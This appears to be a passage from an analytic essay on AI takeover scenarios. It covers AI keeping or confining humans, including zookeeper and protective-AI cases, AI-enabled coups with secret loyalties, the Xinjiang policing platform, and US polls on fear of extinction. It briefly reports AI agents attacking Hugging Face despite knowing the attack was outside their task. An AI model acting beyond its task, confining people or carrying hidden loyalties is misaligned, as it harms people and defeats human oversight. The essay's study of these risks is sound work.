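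The estimate for industrial growth depends on how likely an AI is to have some motive for keeping people alive. Greenblatt thought there was about an 85% chance of at least a small motive, either because the AI cared or because somebody would pay it. He gave a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or be in an industrial race with other AIs. It might also never get around to protecting humans, just as people and organisations often neglect easy, low-priority tasks. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and saves most people from the growth. He then raised their chances slightly, because the AI might care a lot or not want to grow quickly.

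A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions still put the chance that an AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%. He gave only 1% to preferences from training, and most of the rest to trade with aliens. He thought these aliens would need an unusual kind of kindness, because they would have to mind the loss of humans even if a trillion happy beings lived elsewhere. If his figure replaced Greenblatt's 85% and everything else stayed the same, industrial growth would kill most people in roughly nine out of ten AI takeovers. Nobody has measured the chance that an AI would care, and most of the disagreement about survivors is over how high it is.

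Greenblatt also defines death more broadly than usual, to include changing people without their consent until they are extremely different, and copying their minds into a computer if they would have objected. Copying the minds of people who agree doesn't count as death, even if their bodies are gone. He also counted extinction only if it happened within 300 years. His 25% is therefore not quite the chance of extinction as defined here. The other 75% includes worlds with reserves, but also worlds in which most people go on living where they live now.

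### What kind of life each reason would buy

An AI that keeps humans for a purpose has to keep only as much of them as the purpose requires.

| Reason for keeping humans | Least that would satisfy it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | A few specimens, or records | The AI has learned enough |
| Slight care | People alive in a shelter, perhaps altered | Something it cares about more gets in the way |
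| Insurance | Skilled people with tools | The AI builds better backups |
| Outside buyers | Whatever the buyers will pay for | The buyers never appear, or lose interest |

An AI could keep humans alive for any of these reasons without leaving them free. Insurance comes closest to requiring freedom, because people need skills and tools to repair anything, but the AI would watch them more closely because they had both. An AI that cared about people could also respect what they want, but it wouldn't have to.

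The argument that keeping humans alive would take few of an AI's resources is also less comforting when applied to people's surroundings. Redwood Research ranked three options by the resources they would require. Leaving Earth intact would take the most, keeping people alive in a shelter would take less, and keeping only digital copies might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. All three would use a very small share, but an AI with a weak enough preference for keeping people alive might still boil the oceans and put people in the shelter. A more generous AI might let everyone stay on Earth but never let them leave. That would also be confinement, although most people would notice little difference in their daily lives.

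In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a "zookeeper" AI that keeps some humans alive because doing so takes almost none of its resources. It keeps a breeding population for much the same reason that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. It gives its humans food, safety and enough stimulation to make them interesting to watch, and they sometimes lament their fate. Tegmark noted that people design zoos to please visitors more than pandas, so he expected life in the human zoo to be less fulfilling than it could be.

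Tegmark's zoo could also begin with good intentions. Designers might tell a friendly AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy, and it might do so by confining them in an enormous happiness factory with virtual reality and recreational drugs. In this version, the AI keeps humans because it is following its instructions, not out of curiosity, and the designers forgot to specify anything besides safety and happiness.

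### The comparison with animals

In October 2026, the animal-rights group Rise for Animals published *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, in which Lindsey Soffes wrote that people fear a more powerful being will treat them the way they treat animals they consider less intelligent. The group also warned that AI is learning from how people treat animals and could one day apply the same logic to humans.

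The treatment of animals shows how badly a weaker species can fare even when no one hates it. Farm animals now outweigh wild mammals by more than ten to one. But people keep most of them for food, which an AI wouldn't need. The comparison with farms is therefore more relevant to arguments that AI would keep humans for their labour, while zoos and nature reserves are a closer match for humans who are no longer useful.

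Zoos and reserves depend on human feelings that an AI may not have. People like pandas partly because a panda's round face reminds them of a baby's, and humans evolved to care about babies. An AI has no such evolutionary history, although its training includes a great deal of human writing about kindness. If it learns from human behaviour, as Rise for Animals fears, its examples will include both slaughterhouses and sanctuaries. The analogy also leaves out that people choose how they train AI, an influence pandas never had over how humans developed.

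Animals also benefit from disagreement among humans, an advantage that a conquered humanity might lack. Wolves don't need most people to like them, because a minority who do can buy land, lobby governments and take hunters to court. If a single AI, or a million copies with identical goals, ruled the world, there might be no such minority. But if several AIs with different goals shared power, one that cared about people might be enough to save some of them, provided the others let it have a little land.

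### Coexistence without catastrophe

A more optimistic argument, drawn from biology and game theory, is that powerful creatures with different goals usually coexist. Some cooperate. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves hunt rodents among them, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, or as criminal gangs often do when a war would do them more harm than good. Most species ignore one another. People rarely think about plankton, and a superintelligence might take as little interest in people.

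Supporters of this view accept that AI would be far more capable than any animal, but they don't think this makes catastrophe more likely. They argue that an AI that could easily wipe people out could also easily avoid them or cooperate with them, so greater ability alone is no reason to expect it to kill them.

The argument is a useful corrective to the assumption that any conflict of goals must end in a fight to the death. But a species can coexist more easily with a neighbour that has little power to affect it. People left jellyfish alone for thousands of years when they could do nothing else, and growing human industry has disturbed species that nobody had any quarrel with. Supporters concede that this happened to many animals and plants in the rainforest. The examples are also biased towards success, because they come from species that survived alongside people and leave out extinct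 ones such as woolly mammoths and moas.

Humans are also more like those species than like plankton, because they live on land that an AI might want for its factories. Coexistence looks most plausible if the AI stops growing early or moves elsewhere, or if several powers hold one another in check.

Some supporters of the coexistence argument would count domestication as a success. A Bengal cat doesn't have to hunt for food, and it would seem strange to call its life a catastrophe. People who lived like that might be healthier and safer than most people are now, but they would be disempowered and have no way to leave if their keepers stopped looking after them.

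## Confinement for protection and confinement by people who use AI

Most of the AIs discussed so far would confine people for purposes of their own, but people could be confined without a hostile AI. The AI that runs Tegmark's happiness factory is following instructions to keep people safe. People could also use AI to confine others, and in western China the government has already used software to help choose whom to detain.

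### Machines that guard people from harm

In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer to do everyone's work for free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They replace the police and the bank tellers, then stop people from doing anything that might hurt them. If someone resists, they operate on his brain to make him happy. Sledge invented the humanoids after his earlier discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet. He tries to stop them and fails, and after they operate on him too, he says he is happy in their care.

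Science fiction readers already knew about friendly robots from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, published in 1942. The first forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm through inaction. Williamson viewed the same benevolent robots differently, according to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*. He said in a 1991 interview that the feeling behind the story came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so frightened for him that she kept him too long in a crib, which he called a "psychological prison".

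The film *I, Robot* (2004) takes Asimov's laws in a similar direction. VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer, concludes that people will cause their own extinction if nobody restrains them. It sends robots into American cities to keep people indoors under a curfew, and lets the robots use force on anyone who resists.

Both stories pass the motive test more easily than *The Terminator*, whose camps have no clear purpose. A machine that aims to protect people has to keep them alive, so it has a reason to feed and house them. The stories do less well on the other tests. The humanoids depend on "rhodomagnetics", an invented physics. VIKI controls every robot from one core, and when two people and a friendly robot destroy it, all the robots go back to normal at once.

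Sledge's failure is more realistic than VIKI's. He expected people to misuse the humanoids, so he made them impossible to tamper with, which also prevented him from correcting his own mistake. Developers of real AI face a version of this problem, since protections that stop thieves from changing a system's goals could also stop its owners from changing them.

### From a safety instruction to a locked door

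Nick Bostrom described the general problem in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it *perverse instantiation*. An AI does what people asked for, but the most effective way to do it is destructive and not what they intended. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles directly instead of making them happy. A summary of Bostrom's argument on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, adds that if the programmers rule out interfering with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

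An instruction about safety could lead to worldwide confinement only if the AI pursued safety while giving little or no weight to what people would give up for it, had enough power to confine everyone, and nobody could correct it.

People often trade some safety for other benefits. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, but almost nobody wants to ban driving, because people also value getting to places. An AI that cared only about preventing deaths would ban it immediately, then go on to remove smaller risks. In Bostrom's account, even an AI with the modest goal of making ten paperclips might never finish, because it could always become a little more certain that it had made ten. Similarly, an AI that had reduced someone's yearly risk of a fatal accident to one in a million could reduce it further by locking another door.

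The AI's behaviour would depend heavily on how its goal was worded. An AI that had to keep every living person alive for as long as possible would have a reason to put them in padded rooms. One that had to minimise future deaths might cause extinction by preventing births, since everyone who is born eventually dies. If the goal also required people to be content, Williamson's surgery would satisfy it. Sledge no longer objects after his operation, so under the definitions used here he is no longer subjugated, although he has no more power than before.

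A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed solving the problem by telling the AI to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The commenter argued that if the AI couldn't understand that condition, there was no reason to think it could understand "make ten paperclips". This is a good answer for paperclips, but it works less well for safety. Protecting people largely means changing what would otherwise happen to them, so someone still has to decide how much interference is acceptable.

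A protective AI might not need to confine anyone, though. A superintelligence could perhaps cure diseases and build cars that hardly ever crashed. If its goal was to make life about as safe as people wanted, it could then stop. It would confine people only if it kept removing small risks after that, whatever they thought.

### Whether an AI would misunderstand

When Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, it was hard to see how anyone could get a concept like safety into a computer. Programmers seemed to need to define it in code before the machine was clever enough to understand it, and any definition would leave something out. Language models instead learn what people mean by "safe" from an enormous amount of writing before developers train them to follow instructions.

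Matthew Barnett made this objection in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and could not only describe what its users intended but generally acted on it, instead of following their literal words. Newer models are much more capable. Someone who asks one how to keep an elderly relative safe at home will probably get advice about handrails and is very unlikely to get a plan for locking the relative in.

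Bostrom had already answered part of this objection. He expected a superintelligence to know what its programmers meant but still pursue the goal they had actually given it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provide some evidence that an AI can know what was intended and not act on it, since they wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried it out anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares gave another reason for caution in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that developers grow AIs through training and have limited ability to predict or control what they will do. Their example was Grok 3, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. They acknowledged that its builders might have caused this by accident while pushing the model in some other direction.

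The reply shows that a system can understand an aim without having it, but it also weakens the specific argument that an AI would confine people to protect them. If training gives an AI a goal its developers didn't intend, there is no special reason for that goal to be human safety. The AI would confine people for their protection only if its goal were almost right, so that it valued their safety but gave too little weight to their freedom, or none. Literal misreadings like the one about smiling now look unlikely. It is easier to imagine an AI that is somewhat too cautious on people's behalf, but people would notice and complain, so the outcome would depend on whether they could still change the AI.

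Governments already confine people to protect them. In the spring of 2022, Shanghai kept most of its 25 million residents at home for about two months to stop the spread of Covid-19. Chinese cities also used phone apps that showed a green code to people who could move around freely and a red one to people who couldn't. That June, officials in Henan province gave red codes to bank customers who were trying to protest about their frozen savings, which shows how easily officials can use a system designed for protection to control people for other reasons. The authorities punished five of the officials. In December, after protests in several cities and with the virus spreading anyway, China dropped most of its Covid restrictions. People could still correct the policy in this case, although it took a long time.

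### The policing platform in Xinjiang

China's Xinjiang region is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data about residents and picks out people for officials to investigate. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), by Human Rights Watch, examines the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the system. The organisation obtained a copy of the app and enlisted Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, so they learned much more about the app than about the central system, which they called largely "a black box".

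Officials entered people's height to the centimetre and the colour of their cars, and the system linked these details to their national identity numbers. It tracked the location of their phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored their use of electricity and petrol stations. Human Rights Watch had learned from procurement documents that the system also collected data from checkpoints, security cameras, and "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Some of the cameras had facial recognition or night vision. The app's code suggested that the system also used parcel delivery records.

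The system flagged people who used a phone registered to someone else, used more electricity than "normal", or left their home area without police permission. The app treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. It also listed "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious. Some flags concerned religion, such as giving money to a mosque, but most applied to behaviour unrelated to religion or ethnicity.

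Officials then investigated the people the system flagged and sent some of them to "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that up to one million people were in these camps. The authorities put others under house arrest, or barred them from leaving their home area, entering public places or going abroad. As the term is used here, people in the camps or under house arrest were confined, while those under the milder restrictions could at least move around and work.

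Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analysed a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from part of Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged. One, whom the organisation called Ms T, was listed for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry recorded four calls she had received from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length in seconds. Researchers rang the number and reached her sister, who had heard through an intermediary that Ms T now worked in a factory and could go home only at weekends. The sister believed the work was forced.

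Other reasons on the list included repeatedly switching off a phone, being "generally untrustworthy", and being born after the 1980s. Officials had detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but accused none of those people of committing, plotting or supporting violence. About four in five of them were on the list because they were related to someone else under suspicion.

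| Step | What the software did | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Defining suspicion | Applied the criteria | Decided what the state would treat as suspicious |
| Gathering data | Combined records from cameras, checkpoints and other sources | Visited homes, questioned people and entered the answers |
| Picking people out | Flagged them and prompted an investigation | Investigated, and sometimes arrested people to fill quotas |
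| Deciding on detention | Supplied information | Made the decision |
| Restricting movement | Sent alerts to checkpoints | Stopped, arrested and guarded people |

China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve an arrest. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either was involved, and concluded that police and other administrative officials alone decided whom to detain. The software flagged people for officials to look at, and being flagged seems to have counted heavily against them, but there is no evidence that the software by itself sent anyone to a camp.

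The Chinese government says the camps are vocational training centres, as Oudtshoorn Courant's *Big data 'turbocharged' repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020) reported. It justifies the surveillance as counter-terrorism, and there had been attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi. In a March 2019 white paper, it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. It has also claimed its predictive technology targets criminals "with precision". In December 2019 the region's governor announced that all the trainees had "graduated".

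The claim of precision is hard to reconcile with a list that includes people for being young. But the list covers only part of one prefecture, and it came from an anonymous source through Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the United States government. When Human Rights Watch checked the list, Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives, and two experts on Xinjiang judged it authentic. The app provides stronger evidence of how the system worked, because researchers could examine its code.

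Much of the system seemed to consist of simple rules. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, the app prompted officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system did anything more advanced, and thought it might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed. By the standards of 2026, software like this barely counts as AI. The repression in Xinjiang depended much more on labour than on software. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit and monitor residents. If all of them had served at once, there would have been one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region.

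The company that built the Xinjiang platform made another for Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. A procurement document from January 2020 put its price at nearly $43 million. Human Rights Watch could not establish how officials were using the new platform.

### What happens when officials get tired

An official in Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that he and his colleagues could never have completed all their checks properly. At first, if they marked someone as suspicious, the village committee and the police took that person away. Later this rarely happened. When the system lost track of someone, the officials went to his house and prompted him to say he had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere. If he agreed, they recorded that everything was fine. The official couldn't say whether they did this out of conscience or exhaustion.

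This must have kept some people out of the camps, though it was hardly a rebellion, since the same official described arresting drunkards and "people who are lazy" to fill quotas. The app was meant to prevent such evasion by scoring officials on their work and letting their supervisors monitor them, but it could not detect that the answers were worthless.

More capable AI could do this work without getting tired or deliberately overlooking anything. Questioning 13 million people for ten minutes a week would take about 54,000 officials working 40 hours each. A language model could hold many of these conversations at once, compare the answers with phone records, and report every inconsistency. It might make more mistakes than a careful official, but by then few officials were careful. Arresting and guarding people would still require humans, or robots that could replace them, so clerks are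 likely to become unnecessary before guards and soldiers do.

Outsiders know about the system in Xinjiang partly because people inside it talked. Someone leaked the Aksu list, and the official described the evasion. A government with fewer human clerks would have fewer people who could do either.

### Rule without helpers

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued against stories about an evil genius with an army of robots by pointing out that the villain would need helpers. In a passage that *Superintelligence 12* quotes, he said that these co-conspirators would have to be perfectly secret, loyal and competent, and that the plot would have to survive betrayal, blunders and bad luck.

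Even dictators now rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued in *AI-enabled coups* that AI able to do those jobs might let a small group, or even one person, seize power without their cooperation. The most likely plotters, in their view, would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, who might succeed even in an established democracy. Their argument concerns future systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers.

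Replacing helpers is the first of three dangers they identified. The second is that someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI during its development. An army might then adopt a system that seemed to obey its commanders but would side with somebody else in a crisis. The third is that a few senior people in a company or government could get exclusive use of abilities that nobody else could match.

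In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson described three ways such a coup could happen. Plotters might turn an existing army against the state, a private group might build its own AI-controlled forces, or elected leaders might use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. In each case, the more reliably a system obeys its owner, the more useful it is to an owner who wants to seize power.

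The argument assumes that rulers' need for helpers has restrained them in the past, and the historical record is mixed. In the Philippines in 1986, soldiers sent against the crowds in Manila would not fire on them, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled within days. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of a KGB special unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. He went to prison, and other officers led the troops into the city.

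Refusal has given much less protection to unpopular minorities. Before a massacre of Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who didn't feel able to take part. About a dozen of roughly 500 accepted at once. In Xinjiang, officials evaded some of their work but still filled the camps.

These are only a few cases, but they suggest that refusal works best when soldiers face crowds of their compatriots and it is unclear who will win. AI that replaced soldiers would therefore make the biggest difference to coups and mass protests. It would matter less for confining a minority, because governments have usually found people willing to do that. In those cases, AI would mainly make confinement cheaper and easier to prolong.

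If AI replaced soldiers and clerks, fewer people would be able to refuse orders, and more of those people would work for the companies that supply the AI. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a critical commentary, describes an early example. Anthropic would not let the United States government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. According to the commentary, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a threat to the supply chain on 27 February 2026 and barred it from government contracts. A company can refuse in place of the thousands of workers its AI would replace, but the government can punish it or find another supplier.

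Davidson and colleagues recommended that AI companies make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several other parties. They also recommended that governments set principles for their own use of AI and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Buying from several providers would make it harder for one disloyal system to take over an army, but it could also make it easier for a government to get around a company that refused to help it.

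### How the routes compare

| | People who use AI | An AI with orders to protect people | An AI with purposes of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Keeping power, fear of revolt, hatred | Safety, with too little weight on freedom | Labour, curiosity, slight care or insurance |
| Precedent | Xinjiang, and many camps before it | Quarantines, but run by people | None |
| Missing steps to confinement in one country | None | The AI gets control there and people cannot correct it | The AI gets control there and needs living people |
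| Missing steps to confinement of humanity | Worldwide rule that never ends | A takeover, with a goal that is almost right | A takeover, and a lasting reason to keep people |

Confinement by people who use AI is by far the most likely of the three in any one country, because it has already happened and the motives are familiar. An independent AI would need a motive that nobody has observed in a machine, and abilities that no machine yet has. The three are much closer in likelihood for humanity as a whole, because Xinjiang's camps held perhaps one person in 8,000 worldwide and no regime has ever ruled the whole world. AI might help a ruler win wars and keep his supporters united, and it could go on enforcing his orders after his death.

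A coup by people using AI might also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* thought that people who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because they would have to trust the AI to carry out the takeover and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. A ruler who had replaced his guards with machines because people might disobey him would have no human guards to stop the machines if they disobeyed.

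## What polls have found about fear of extinction

In the weeks after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, several pollsters asked Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported the highest figure, with 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, the London firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. About 63% called it moderate or higher, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

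Earlier polls vary just as much. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026). In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll, covered by Android Central, 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity some day. A separate YouGov poll in spring 2026 found 45% concerned about AI causing human extinction (YouGov, 2026).

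Quinnipiac and YouGov asked people how worried they were about an outcome, which is a *concern question*. The other three polls used a *likelihood question*, about how probable people thought the outcome was or how great a risk they considered it.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What people rated | Answers | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% | 73% concerned |
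| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, other answers 37% | 63% at least moderate |
| YouGov | September 2026 | US liberals and conservatives | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Concerned | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
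| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens, online | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very concerned 18%, somewhat 27%, not very 22%, not at all 16%, not sure 18% | 45% concerned |
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | US adults | Whether AI will destroy humanity some day | Likely | 53% |

Much of the spread comes from how pollsters phrased the questions and which answers they offered, so the difference between 27% in June and 73% in September does not mean that fear of extinction nearly tripled.

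Headlines can also make a result sound stronger than it was. Politico summed up its poll as 63% of Americans saying AI "could destroy humanity one day", and Common Dreams reported this as fear, under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But that 63% includes the 26% of respondents who called the risk moderate, and only 37% called it significant or almost certain.

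The 17% who chose "almost certain" are more surprising. If they meant it literally, about one American in six is more pessimistic than Kokotajlo, who gives AI a 70% chance of going horribly wrong. Some may have meant only that they dislike where AI is heading. Others may think extinction is almost certain but a long way off, since the question was about what AI would eventually do.

Public First also asked what people made of AI leaders' warnings that the technology could kill everyone. About half thought the leaders really believe this, while 26% shared the sceptics' suspicion that they say it to make their products look more powerful.

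### YouGov's series since 2023

YouGov is the best source on how opinion has changed, because it has asked the same question since April 2023. Its first poll (YouGov, 2023) surveyed 20,810 people, far more than its later polls, and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about human extinction from AI. A poll that November (YouGov, 2023) found 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported the lowest figure, 36%, from a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. YouGov (2025) then found that concern rose between March and June 2025.

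| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| November 2023 | 43% | −3 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | −7 |
| March 2025 | 37% | +1 |
| June 2025 | 43% | +6 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | +2 |

Some of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The 2025 and 2026 polls each had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for the difference between two such polls is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The rise from 43% to 45% is well within that margin, and the rise from 37% to 43% only just exceeds it. The fall from 46% to 36% is too large to attribute to chance.

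YouGov draws its samples from an *opt-in panel*, a pool of volunteers, and weights them to match the population. Volunteers may differ from other people in ways that weighting doesn't correct, so the true level of concern could be somewhat higher or lower than 45%. The trend is more reliable than the level, provided the panel has differed from the population in the same way throughout.

Concern about extinction fell in 2024 but was roughly back to its starting level by the spring of 2026, even though AI had become far more capable. Beliefs about how intelligent AI will become also seem to have changed little. In YouGov (2024), 44% thought it likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. Two years later the figure was again 44%, and another 10% thought AI was already more intelligent than people.

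General unease about AI did not dip along with fear of extinction. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether people are more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, including one in August 2024, a few months before YouGov's low point.

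The polls do not show why concern about extinction fell. It may follow the news. YouGov's first poll came shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 and a widely publicised open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. By late 2024 the subject had mostly dropped out of the news. But concern was rising again by June 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned, so his posts cannot have started the increase.

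In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac described this as little changed since March, although over the summer OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Coxon had said that AI could kill everyone. People may regard a threat to the species and AI's effect on their daily lives as almost separate subjects.

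By early October, most Americans at least wanted AI developers to slow down. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). An earlier Quinnipiac poll gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

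### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If about a quarter of adults are liberals, their 19-point rise would add only about 5 points to the share of all adults who worry.

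Politico's poll seemed to show something different. *Poll* (2026), an article on the conservative news site The Blaze, stressed how closely Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters agreed. In both groups, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and similar shares called the risk moderate. They differed mostly on the answer in between, with 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters calling the risk significant.

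Those figures add up to 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters who saw at least a moderate risk. The Express Tribune gave the totals as 70% and 60%. Either way, Politico's poll also found the left more worried, by 10 or 11 points.

Politico's gap is probably smaller than YouGov's partly because the polls compared different groups. YouGov's figures are for people who call themselves liberal or conservative, which leaves out moderates. Politico compared each candidate's voters, who included many moderates, and that would tend to narrow the gap. The polls also asked different questions, and someone who thinks a risk is moderate may or may not be concerned about it.

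Other polls differ on how closely views of AI follow party. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covered a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults taken on 16–18 September, reported that views of AI did not closely follow age or party. Days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious.

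The gap also seems to have opened before September. In a YouGov survey from February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some kind of technology would end the human race. The question didn't mention AI, but the 9-point gap is close to what Politico found half a year later.

Together, these results suggest that people on the left now worry more about extinction than people on the right. The gap appears to be about 10 points between the parties' voters and larger between committed liberals and conservatives. The two sides are further apart on some other AI issues. Common Dreams cited an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

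Politicians' statements don't seem to explain the gap. Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in September to ban the development of superintelligence. But if conservatives were taking their views from Trump, their concern should have fallen since 2023, and it has hardly changed. Even among Trump's voters, slightly more wanted to pause AI development (44%) than to continue it (40%). Liberals may have become more worried because they distrust an administration that wants AI to advance quickly, although none of these polls tested that.

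### Sex, age and use of AI

Women seem somewhat more pessimistic about AI than men. In YouGov's survey of spring 2026, 50% of women and 40% of men expected AI's effects on society to be negative. The share varied less by age, from 41% among people aged 30 to 44 to 49% among those aged 45 to 64, and was 44% in both the youngest and oldest groups. These figures concern AI's effects on society, so they are only an indirect guide to who fears extinction.

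Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, asked people about 16 concerns about AI and tested which personal characteristics predicted their answers. Being a woman and being spiritual each had a modest effect. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

The whole model explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern scores. Guesses based on it would typically be only about 4% closer to a person's actual score than guessing the average every time. Sex, religion and politics are therefore weak predictors of how worried a person is about AI.

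How much people use AI may matter more. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. MarketingProfs reported a similar pattern in late 2024, when 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, 13 points above the average.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if fear of extinction came mainly from unfamiliarity. It is also surprising because regular users are more hopeful about AI in other respects. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least once a week expected it to be good for society, almost twice the share of Americans overall. The simplest explanation is that people who use AI a lot tend to think it is powerful, so they expect both larger benefits and larger dangers.

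Other explanations are possible. Someone who has never tried AI may have no opinion about whether it will end the world, and "not sure" answers lower the share who are concerned. People who used AI often in early 2023 were also early adopters, while today's users are more ordinary. How much people say they know about AI also depends partly on their age and gender. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found that younger people, especially younger men, were more likely to say they had a working or advanced knowledge of AI.

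Having worked in the technology industry seems to make no difference. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

### What people worry about more

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that AI would not harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. When CBS asked about the two dangers separately, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to harm others.

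This fits the conclusion that confinement by people who use AI is more likely in any one country than confinement by an independent AI. It does not show that most people consider extinction the lesser danger, because the harm people do to humanity could include extinction. Someone who expects a terrorist to design a virus with AI would belong to the 52%. The 33% is a large share for a danger that most people knew only from films until recently.

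YouGov's spring 2026 survey asked people how concerned they were about ten possible effects of AI, chosen at random from a list of fifteen, and later asked everyone about the end of the human race.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 23% | 80% |
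| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 27% | 81% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% | 23% | 75% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 28% | 72% |
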